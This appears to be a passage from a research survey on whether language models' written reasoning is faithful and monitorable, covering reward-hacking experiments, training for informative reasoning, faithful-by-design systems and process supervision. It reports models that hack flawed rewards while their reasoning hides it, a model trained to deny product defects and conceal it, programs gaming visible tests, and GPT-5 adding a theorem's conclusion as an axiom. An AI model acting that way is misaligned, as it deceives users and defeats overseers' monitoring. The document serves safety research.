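A language model acting as a monitor then read the prompt's intent and the written reasoning, and predicted whether the model that wrote the reasoning was pursuing a different aim. The score is the share of hacks the monitor caught, adjusted for hacks that would have happened without the flawed reward, multiplied by a measure of how well it avoided false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The ranges cover the three models.

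| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, flawed reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging responses | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Programming | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some models wrote responses three times too long after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. Their reasoning still described the task in the prompt, although training had taught them to do something else.

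A hint test would not detect this failure, because the prompt contains no hint to mention. The behaviour comes from the model's training history, which the model may be unable to describe. Jia and colleagues' measure of completeness would also miss the failure, because the measure covers only influences in the prompt.

The flawed rewards are harsher than most real ones. A faulty set of tests normally accepts correct programs as well as some wrong ones, but this reward gave nothing to a program that passed every test, so models had to work against their instructions to earn it. The programming scores also varied a lot between repeated runs. Monitorability stayed low as hacking increased, so the written reasoning is better described as never having included the new habit than as having become less honest.

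### Training models to report influences

Researchers have tried to give models the missing incentive to report what influences their answers, most directly by training them on reasoning that does so. According to Yan and Hewitt, Turpin and colleagues (2025) rewrote chains of thought to state how a cue had affected the answer, then fine-tuned the model on the rewrites. They wanted the model to say so if it later learned to exploit a flaw in its reward.

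The model is trained here by imitation, which raises the probability of every token in the rewritten text. Suppose the model at first gives the sentence "I'm choosing D because the professor suggested it" a probability of 1%. The loss on that sentence is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training that raises the probability to 50% lowers the loss to about 0.7. The loss is the same whether or not the professor's suggestion changed the answer. A model could therefore learn to say that every cue it sees influenced its answer, which would help a monitor find possible influences but would be false whenever the cue had no effect.

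Counterfactual simulation training, developed by Hase and Potts (2026), ties a model's written reasoning more closely to its behaviour. Yan and Hewitt explain that the method creates altered versions of an input and trains the model on reasoning that lets a monitor predict its answers to them. This turns the prediction test that Jacovi and Goldberg described into a training signal.

Suppose the model answers D when the Huhulian question includes the professor's remark and B when it doesn't. A text that argues for D on its merits would lead the monitor to predict D for both versions, which is wrong for the version without the remark, so the text would score 0. A text that attributes the answer to the professor's view would let the monitor predict a different answer for that version, so it would score 1. If the model answers D either way, the scores are reversed, so naming the professor every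 time is no longer a reliable way to score well.

This approach is limited because somebody has to think of each alteration, such as removing the professor's remark. Yan and Hewitt object that both methods assume some knowledge of how a model will misbehave, even though monitoring is mainly used to catch misbehaviour that nobody foresaw.

In their own method, they try to discover the influence from the training run. They collect attempts that earned different rewards at different points in training and have a language model propose descriptions of what earns a higher reward. They test each description by adding it to the untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that most increases that model's reward. During training, they include this description in the prompt, and the model learns to reason about it.

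This raised monitorability by an average of 0.24 on one score and 0.42 on the other, across the tasks and models where hacking had developed. A model judging responses wrote about a "preference to response labeled as written by Gemini irrespective of content", and one writing programs wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method is not designed to stop the hacking. It also depends on the flaw being simple enough for a language model to describe from examples, as all three flaws were.

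### Rewarding text that is informative about the output

Anwar and colleagues avoid specifying any influence. They reward written reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows, beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, and the reward for each pair is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

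where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning texts in the group. It estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Huhulian question, one of which ends in D, and the answer is a single token. D has a probability of 90% after that attempt's own reasoning, and 60%, 30% and 20% after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the model had settled on D in advance, D might have a probability of 90% after the reasoning from all four attempts, and the reward would be ln(0.9/0.9) = 0.

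A model could earn this reward in unhelpful ways, so the researchers added two safeguards. They cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training focuses on the least informative texts rather than those that are already clear. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given text. This discourages it from, for example, tracking the ball under the cups by opening sentences with "so" or "thus", because those words would have to lead to new answers.

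The researchers' first tests used models whose reasoning had already become less informative. One was Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while keeping this out of its reasoning. Another was GPT-OSS 120B, which had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and hide that it was doing so. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests. This model's reasoning had not already become less informative, and the monitor had to predict from part of it whether the response would be safe.

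| What the monitor did | Before | After the new reward | After a reward for length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught programs that cheated | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Caught denials of defects | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| Predicted safety, HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| Predicted safety, StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| Predicted safety, SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% |

The last three rows average the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows that longer reasoning can't explain the gains, and on the harmful requests the new reward made the reasoning somewhat shorter.

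The share of programs in which the model cheated also fell, from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share that passed all the tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, because the model moved to different reasoning that led to correct programs. They call it revelation when the model keeps its strategy but writes it down. The reward is the same for both, so training could in principle produce a model that cheats just as often and admits it.

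Without the penalty on new meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheating programs but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest ones, compared with 3.9% with it. Only 20.7% of the programs were correct.

The evidence of transfer comes from another experiment, in which GPT-OSS 120B first learned to keep its reasoning short. A language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, shortening lowered the rating from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward on similar questions recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It also recovered 42% of the loss on general-knowledge questions and 24% on competition mathematics, though the model had not trained on either.

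The gain transfers, but it is small, since the 24% is about 0.06 points on the four-point scale. A simple reward for length was also competitive here, so some of the recovery may come just from writing more. The harmful-request results don't test transfer between sets, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each set.

### Informative text and faithful text

Anwar and colleagues checked for faithfulness separately, since monitoring can improve without the reasoning becoming more faithful. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the output changed, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning and the output agreed. Both measures rose in the programming and product-defect experiments. Before training, the reasoning often described a general solution while the program only listed the expected results of the visible tests. After training, the reasoning more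 often described what the program did.

On the harmful requests, the written reasoning affected the output no more after training than before. It was more consistent with the output, however, and fewer partial reasoning texts contained a plan to comply that the model then dropped. This consistency helps a monitor but is little evidence of whether the plan produced the response.

They also used a version of Du and colleagues' restarts to count how many reasoning texts contained at least one passage that changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share rose from 37.4% to about 42% in the better of two runs, but the margins of error on both figures are about 7 points. On a set of ethical judgements, the share rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue. The texts there had also become about twice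 as long, with consequential passages more thinly spread. These increases are too small and uncertain to show that the model had come to rely more on its reasoning. (The gains from FaithMATE were also small.)

Like Jia and colleagues' formula for completeness, the reward doesn't detect when the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. If the professor's remark prompts the model to argue only for D, that argument can earn a high reward without mentioning the professor. Counterfactual simulation would penalise the omission, but only if someone also tried the question without the remark.

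Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. In any later stage that rewards only answers, omissions from the written reasoning would again have no direct effect on the reward. As models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, more of their outputs will be nearly certain before the reasoning begins, so this reward will provide less training signal.

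## Systems whose answers are computed from the stated steps

Training can make a model more likely to use its written steps, but the model may still answer directly from the prompt. Some researchers instead design the system so that the part that produces the answer receives little or nothing except the stated steps. These designs differ considerably in what they guarantee, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a claim that a system is interpretable by design needs as much checking as any other explanation.

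### Running the steps as a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the work between two parts. A language model translates the question into a program, and an interpreter, the ordinary software that executes code, runs it. For the Huhulian question, the program could be:

```
owners = 30          # % of Huhulians with at least one television
four_or_more = 24    # % of those owners with at least four
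answer = owners * four_or_more / 100
```

The interpreter returns 7.2. If someone changes the 24 to 20, it returns 6. When Lanham and colleagues inserted the same error into ordinary written reasoning, the model could have used the question to restore the 24. The interpreter never receives the question, so it can't correct the error or reach 7.2 another way.

The final letter could still stay the same after the edit if a further line picked the choice nearest to the result. The interpreter also skips the comments after the # signs, so a false comment beside a correct line would have no effect.

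The design guarantees that the answer is whatever the code computes. It guarantees nothing about how the network came to write that code.

*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic problems. A language model translates the problem and its goal into a symbolic language, and a solver derives the answer by fixed rules. Another component then translates the result into ordinary language. If that component is a language model, the solver's result is still guaranteed to follow from the symbolic steps, but the final wording is not guaranteed to match that result.

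*Logic-LM* describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But this condition concerns whether the answer is right, because the symbolic steps produce the solver's answer even when the translation of the problem is wrong.

### When the model runs the steps itself

If a language model carries out the steps itself, writing them like code does not guarantee that the answer is computed from them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) gives a prompt that tells a model to list the variables and constants in a question, translate the question into symbols, solve it in symbols and state a short answer. The same network does all of this and can still read the original question, so it can reach an answer without using the symbols it wrote.

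*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's decision follows from a structure, such as a checklist, that the model fills in first. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a score. The researchers flipped some of the marks, kept everything else the same and asked the model for the score again. Because the formula is fixed, each edit had only one correct score.

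They tested twelve instruction-tuned models on this task and three others. On three of the four, the share of cases in which the decision fitted the model's own structure was roughly 20 percentage points higher than the share in which it also fitted the edited one. These are the figures for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on two of the tasks:

| Task | Decision fits the model's own structure | Decision fits the edited structure |
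|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers from a checklist | 83% | 83% |
| Predicting a program's output from a step-by-step trace | 74% | 17% |

The chemistry score depends on adding up the marks, so the model has to use them. But the model can often work out what a short program returns by reading the program, in which case it doesn't need the trace.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a drawback for a doctor or teacher who hopes to correct a model's decision by correcting its checklist. The two sets of cases are not equally hard, though, because the researchers could only correct structures that the model got wrong.

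Some of the failures may have been arithmetic errors. To rule these out, the researchers had the model pass its structure to a tool that applied the fixed formula, and the gap largely disappeared. Firmer instructions helped only a little, but training models to prefer decisions that followed the edited structure helped substantially. Even with the tool, the model has to copy the checklist into its request, so the tool guarantees only that the answer follows from the checklist it receives, which may differ from the one a person edited.

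### Choosing facts and drawing conclusions separately

Many questions don't reduce to a calculation. A system can still limit what a language model reads when it writes each step. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built such a system for questions that come with a list of relevant facts. It uses separately trained models, each with a different view of the problem:

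- The selection model reads the question, the facts and any earlier conclusions, and chooses which statements to use next. It writes only their labels, such as "sent 3", and software inserts the text.
- The inference model reads the chosen statements, but not the question, and writes something that follows from them. The system adds this conclusion to the facts.
- The halting model reads the question and the latest conclusion and decides whether there is enough to answer. If so, it picks the choice that best matches the conclusion, this time without seeing the question.

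One question was what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model selected the facts that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model generated the conclusion that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. In the next round, the selection model added the fact that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises, and the inference model generated the conclusion that more runways usually mean less congestion. This matched the answer choice "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

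Creswell and Shanahan call a series of steps connected if every statement it uses is either a supplied fact or an earlier conclusion, and valid if it is connected and each conclusion follows logically from the statements chosen for it. Using labels guarantees that the steps are connected, apart from a few malformed outputs that software could filter out. The steps can still be invalid, because the inference model is a neural network and can make mistakes. But the model isn't shown the question, which prevents it from writing a convenient conclusion that its statements don't support. A rival system that was given the whole problem often wrote such conclusions.

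The researchers tested whether the answers depended on the supplied facts by giving each science question the facts from another question. Their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. A model that wrote a proof and then an answer, with access to all the information, fell only from 64.6% to 30.0%, so nearly half of its original accuracy may not have depended on the facts. Part of the difference arose because the researchers' system could answer "Unknown" and the other model could not.

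The selection model is the weak point because it reads the question. If a remark in the question favoured one answer, the selection model could pick only the facts that supported it, and every later step might still be valid. The training did little to encourage this, since the researchers trained each part on correct example steps and never rewarded the system for its final answers. Adding such a reward would remove that protection.

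### Answering subquestions without seeing the question

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes factored decomposition, which doesn't require a list of facts. A model reads the question and writes simpler subquestions. The system sends each subquestion to the model in a fresh context and returns the answers, which the model can use to write more subquestions. When it has enough answers, the model rereads the original question with the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

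To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed and gets the answers 1996 and 2004. On the Huhulian question, a subquestion might be "What is 24% of 30%?" A model answering it isn't given the five choices or a professor's remark about D.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single context. They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 questions from four collections. The two middle rows show results from adapted versions of Lanham and colleagues' truncation and mistake tests.

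| | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts gave the best result on every measure of faithfulness in the table, but kept only 2.1 of the 6.3 points of accuracy that chain of thought had added. Writing subquestions in one context lost almost no accuracy and tripled the effect of planted mistakes, yet it made the model the most easily swayed by a user's suggestion. The answer depended more on the written text, but the model wrote that text with the suggestion in its context. Another kind of bias, in which every worked example in the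 prompt had the answer A, had little effect on any method that used written reasoning.

The rise in sensitivity to mistakes may overstate the gain, because a model that answers a later subquestion without seeing the original question has less chance to notice and correct an earlier error.

Factored decomposition guarantees only that the model answers each subquestion without seeing the rest of the prompt. The model chooses the subquestions after reading any suggestion from the user, so it could word them to favour that suggestion. At the end, it rereads the original question and can disregard its answers to the subquestions. Either of these may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

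Some subquestions also made no sense out of context, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing them. In other cases, the collected answers supported several options, so the model's reasoning did not explain why it chose one of them over the others.

### Answering from the text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the question before the model answers. The model reads the question and writes reasoning of limited length. The system then deletes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. (In a Markovian process, what happens next depends only on the present state, which here is the text.)

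The attention mask that Jia and colleagues used in their measurements still lets information from the question reach the answer through the activations of the reasoning. Deleting the question prevents this, because the network has to recompute every activation from the remaining text.

Viteri and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning to write text that works under this restriction. The reward is

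R = ln π(a | c) − ln π′(a | c′)

where a is the correct answer, c is the reasoning the model wrote, and π is the probability the model gives to the answer after reading only c. The second term is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model and its own reasoning c′. If the trained model gives the answer a probability of 80% and the frozen copy 20% (invented numbers), the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A penalty for writing text that the original model would find unlikely discourages private codes.

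On a task of adding fifteen numbers, Llama 3.1 8B had at first listed the numbers and stated a wrong total. After training, it wrote a running sum, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. The researchers compared this training with the same training for a model that could still see the question when it answered:

| Questions | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, text alone |
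|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Scores fell by 3.6 points on average but by 13 on MMLU, possibly because exam questions often contain details and answer options that are hard to carry over into a short text.

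The design guarantees that the question can influence the answer only through the text. Viteri and colleagues call this sufficiency and don't claim full faithfulness. A model could still work out the answer while reading the question, then write reasoning to fit it or just write the answer down. They consider this unlikely, arguing that a model can't solve a hard problem while reading it. That argument was stronger for the small models they trained than for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can answer most graduate-level science questions without writing any reasoning first.

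Their experiments don't exclude such post-hoc reasoning. When they corrupted the reasoning for ARC Challenge questions, the model that saw only the reasoning lost 25 points more accuracy than the one that also saw the question. We would expect this of any model with nothing else to read. They also found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could predict answers better from the trained model's reasoning. GPT-2 could hardly have decoded a sophisticated private code, so the reasoning was probably in plain language. But reasoning that simply revealed the answer would have helped GPT-2 too.

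In 2026, Jia and colleagues tried to get a similar effect in models that can still attend to the prompt when they answer. They left the rewards unchanged and altered how reinforcement learning updates the weights. One version stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the update is calculated. In another, which they call CoT Gradient, only the reasoning-token positions contribute directly to the update, so training mainly changes how the model writes and represents its reasoning.

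The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on new problems with wrong hints added. The model trained with CoT Gradient solved as many problems without hints as an ordinarily trained copy, and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed one, the hint appeared at least implicitly in about 90% of its reasoning texts. Such signs became rarer during ordinary training. In a separate experiment on repairing programs, models still learned to cheat by listing the expected results of the visible tests, but several of the altered methods made them more likely to state this plan in their reasoning.

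These methods change what a model tends to do, but they guarantee nothing about a particular answer. After training, the model can again attend to the whole prompt when it produces its answer.

### What the translation can hide

An interpreter fixes everything that happens after the program, which leaves the program itself as the place where an unstated influence can act. Suppose a professor's remark in the prompt favours B, 24%, and the model settles on B before writing any code. It could replace the last line of the Huhulian program with

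```
answer = four_or_more
```

The interpreter would return 24. The program looks like an honest misreading of the question, and a reader could not tell from it that the professor influenced the answer. Similarly, a model that had already settled on D from a rough estimate could then write the correct program. In both cases the program determines the system's answer, but the network had chosen that answer before it wrote the program.

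*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models distort a translation to get a particular result. Each of the 303 problems gave some premises in English and a conclusion that was true, false or uncertain. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, then state the conclusion as a theorem and prove or refute it. The researchers counted a translation as gaming if it was unfaithful to the English and allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not.

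The study found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. Even when the prompt told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, they mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A language model examined 124 cases where an accepted proof led to a wrong answer, and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. It judged the translation unfaithful more often with the hint (35%) than without it (16%), but those percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

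The researchers also tried separating the tasks. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, the system locked them, and the model then had to produce a proof. GPT-5 added axioms to the locked set in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof trivial. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest, which suggests that it often added them after a proof had failed. Software can detect these additions by comparing the locked axioms with those in the final version.

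DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked axioms. Its errors were in the translation, and comparing the two stages does not reveal them. In one problem, a premise concerned a win at a place, while the conclusion concerned a win at an event held there. The model translated the premise as a win at the event, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". On the same problem, GPT-5 kept the place and the event distinct, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added it as an axiom. It still reported the answer as uncertain because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate.

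The low rate of gaming includes only the cases the researchers could detect. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It concluded in its reasoning that the answer was uncertain, but it answered True. The correct answer was False. The judging model missed the mistranslation. In both of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the clearest evidence came from the ordinary chain of thought, which the model wrote before the formal steps and the checker does not examine.

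### What a checked proof establishes

Lean verifies that a theorem follows from its axioms, whether the model guessed the proof, worked backward from the conclusion or tried thousands of variations. Someone who has read the axioms and the theorem and accepts that they express what was intended can rely on the result even if the proof doesn't reflect the model's reasoning.

The hard part is deciding whether to accept the axioms. In established areas of mathematics, a shared library already defines many of the terms, which limits the assumptions a model can build into them. In Kim and colleagues' problems, the models had to invent every predicate and axiom themselves. A proof that includes its conclusion among the axioms passes the check but gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

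Running the program shows only that these three lines return 7.2. To find out whether 7.2 answers the question about the Huhulians, a reader has to compare the lines with the question. If the lines are right, the answer is right, whether the model derived them carefully or wrote them to fit an estimate. A reader can therefore check the answer by checking the steps, even though there is usually no way to check whether the steps match the network's internal process.

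That is enough for someone who wants a correct answer, but it doesn't explain why the model chose a particular translation or show whether it would choose differently if a professor's remark were removed.

### Accuracy and range

How the restrictions affect accuracy depends on how well they suit the task. On Creswell and Shanahan's logic problems, the system that separated selection from inference was 88.1% accurate, versus 65.4% for the model that wrote a proof and an answer with everything in view. The system reached 88.1% with the help of a search over alternative series of steps, and its accuracy still dropped to 63.4% on problems that needed five steps. On the harder set of science questions, which included irrelevant facts, it scored 72.9%. A version that wrote whole proofs with the question in view, using the same search and halting model, scored 76.2% but made up facts on 40% of the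 problems.

When Kim and colleagues locked the translation, GPT-5's accuracy on the larger set of problems fell from 85% to 70%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 87% to 76%. When GPT-5 gave a definite answer, it was right 94% of the time in a single pass but only 71% of the time with the stages separated. Separating the stages was meant to prevent unfaithful steps, but it seems to have led GPT-5 to write them, since a model that can't revise a poor translation may have no way to complete the proof faithfully.

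A more serious limitation is that these systems can answer only a limited range of questions. Creswell and Shanahan's system needs someone to supply the relevant facts, and they accept that this is unlikely in most real settings. Programs and solvers work only on questions that have a precise rule for reaching the answer. Somov and colleagues chose their tasks because each had such a rule, and they acknowledge that many real tasks don't.

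A developer can impose a rule on a task that lacks one, but producing the rule's inputs then requires judgement. For example, a hiring system could have a model mark whether each candidate is qualified and whether they are too senior, then use a formula to make the decision from those marks. People could inspect the formula, and changing a mark would change the decision exactly as stated. But a model can treat the same experience as an advantage or as a sign that the candidate is too senior, as in Macar and colleagues' test with résumés. The model would still make that choice when it filled in the marks.

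## Does supervising the steps supervise the process?

Most language models answer with the whole prompt in view, and no interpreter runs their steps. A developer who grades the steps of such a model hopes to shape how it reaches its answers as well as what it writes. That hope depends on five premises:

1. The graded steps help cause the answer.
2. The steps include everything that mattered to the answer.
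3. A grader can tell good steps from bad ones.
4. Rewarding good steps changes the model's computation and not only its text.
5. All of this survives further training and holds for more capable models.

Supervising the steps supervises the process if all five conditions hold. Otherwise, the text can improve without a matching change in the computation.

### Where the argument comes from

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems that people could trust for the same kind of reason. Some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, provide no results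 to train on. They also expected that a system trained on results would eventually have an incentive to game the way those results were measured.

Their solution was to split a task into small pieces that make sense on their own and train a separate component for each. To answer a question, one network might write search queries, another extract the relevant passages and a third summarise them. Each would learn from human demonstrations or feedback. People can read what one component passes to the next, and these steps are part of how the system reaches its answer, much as in Creswell and Shanahan's design.

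A chain of thought can look like the output of a system built from separate parts, but a single network writes all of it. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave a similar warning about MuZero, a game-playing program with separate networks for representing the board, predicting what happens next and choosing moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the part that looks like a model of the game may not describe it in terms a person would recognise. They added that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training keeps whatever internal values make the whole network work. Their argument therefore supports building a system from separate parts much more than it supports grading the lines that one network writes.

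Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight* (2022) proposed the version for language models, in which a model reasons in text and people oversee that text as well as the answer. A year later, Lanham and colleagues published the tests that cut or corrupt a model's reasoning, which give direct evidence about whether the steps cause the answer.

### The steps help cause the answer

This premise is well supported for problems that are hard for the model but has little support for easy ones. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the written reasoning changed the answer far more often on algebra than on school science.

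Du and colleagues restarted Qwen3 models from different steps of their responses, and the results give some support to process supervision. Among responses that ended in a wrong answer, restarts led to that answer more than half the time from the first step onwards in only 1% to 3% of cases with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with it on. In most cases, the wrong answer became likely while the model was writing, which gives a grader something to correct.

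With thinking mode on, restarts mostly reached the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of the smallest model's responses, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But every restart let the model reason again, so the result shows only that it would usually reach the answer by some route, and it may still have needed to write something to get there. Either way, a grader who approves a particular step in such a response learns little about why the model got the answer right.

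Outside influences can also make the steps matter less. Du and colleagues asked the same small model to make 100 ethical judgements. In 58% of its responses, at least one step clearly changed the probability of the final verdict. When the prompt included a cue in favour of one verdict, that share fell to 15%. A grader would then mostly be marking steps that made no measurable difference, in exactly the cases where something other than the merits of the question had decided the answer.

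### The steps include everything that mattered

The evidence against this premise is strong. Hints often change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues found unreported influences even on diagnoses that the model couldn't reach without writing out its reasoning. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) responds to this problem by querying the same model in a separate role as an observer, rather than relying only on the reasoning text.

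Better grading can't correct for an influence that the steps leave out. A grader that sees only the steps has to give the same solution the same marks whether or not the professor's remark prompted it, so training on those marks can't make the model less likely to follow professors.

Supervising the written steps can be useful even if they don't reflect the model's whole process. To teach a model to multiply, a grader needs to see the multiplication, but not why the model trusted the numbers in the question. METR found that when a clue took complex reasoning to use, the model nearly always wrote out that reasoning. Models mainly omit preferences, biases and reasons for trusting a source. These omissions matter less to someone trying to raise mathematics scores than to someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing the right aim.

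### A grader can tell good steps from bad

How well this premise holds depends on what "good" means. Uesato and colleagues made the first careful comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, and they reported separate error rates for answers and for reasoning. The final-answer error rate was the share of problems the model got wrong, and the trace error rate was the share of *correctly answered* problems whose reasoning contained at least one mistake. They separated the two because a program can easily filter out wrong answers, while a faulty explanation that ends in the right answer may reach a student. Their best system improved on the previous best results, lowering the final-answer error rate from 16.8% to 12.7% and the trace error rate from 14.0% to 3.4%.

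To find trace errors, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo the step to reach the correct solution.

The annotators checked the written steps only against the problem, so trace error measures correctness rather than faithfulness to the network's computation. A model that guesses an answer and then writes out a correct multiplication makes no trace error. The fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4% is therefore good evidence that the explanations got better, but it is no evidence that they became more faithful.

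A later audit has the same limit. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to judge solutions, and the model's instructions list "random guessing" among the flaws to look for, even when the final answer is correct. The judge reads only the solution, so it can detect a guess only if the text reveals it.

Newer models continued to reach correct answers through invalid steps. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 new Olympiad-level inequality problems. One automated judge checked the answer, and four others looked for specific flaws, such as generalising from a few convenient values or leaving a gap in the logic. Counting only solutions that passed all five judges lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and its successor o3 levelled off at about 31%. Judging errors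 may explain some of the drop, since the arithmetic judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. These models are also well behind current ones.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found something similar outside mathematics. They gave ten models questions along with passages that contained the answers, and had people label whether the passages supported each step. Among the responses with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This isn't a typical rate, because the researchers chose responses on which automated judges had disagreed. They also distinguish whether the passages support a step from whether the step reflects the model's process. A step can contradict a passage and still accurately record how the model misread it.

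These flawed solutions are a good argument for checking steps, since outcome supervision would reward every one of them. But automated graders vary widely in how well they check steps. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps from three leading models' solutions to recent competition problems, and 42% of the steps were wrong. They then tested 29 automated graders, averaging each grader's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, while six smaller models built specifically to grade steps scored between 38.5% and 64.2%. The weak graders failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct, so training a model against them would teach it very little.

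Stronger models have appeared since, and this is the premise they are most likely to strengthen, but only for judging whether a step is correct. Judging which steps affected the answer is much harder. Du and colleagues found that their judges and trained graders recovered little of that information from correct responses.

### Rewarding good steps changes the computation

Few experiments test this directly. Lightman and colleagues trained only the grader, but Uesato and colleagues also used step grades to train the model that wrote the solutions. At each point, the model proposed 96 possible next steps, and the software kept the one that the grader rated highest. The model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. They compared this with two other kinds of training, starting from a model that had already learned to imitate human solutions:

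| Further training | Wrong answers in a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | 35.0% |
| Rewarding steps, with a grader trained on step labels | 34.4% |
| Rewarding whole solutions, with a grader trained on final answers | 31.2% |

Step feedback changed which answers the model gave, so it changed something in the computation, but it had hardly more effect than feedback on final answers. The most successful grader was trained on final-answer labels and no step labels, yet its verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the grader learned to check steps because checking a step is simpler than solving the problem. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve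 the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

They didn't test whether the answers came to depend more on the steps. Yu and colleagues did test this, in the experiments where a small model learned many puzzles without relying on its reasoning. For eight of those puzzles, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Then they rewarded correct answers as before. With 64 examples of reasoning per puzzle, the score for how much the answer depended on the text ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without examples. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%. On a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation instead of writing vague plans.

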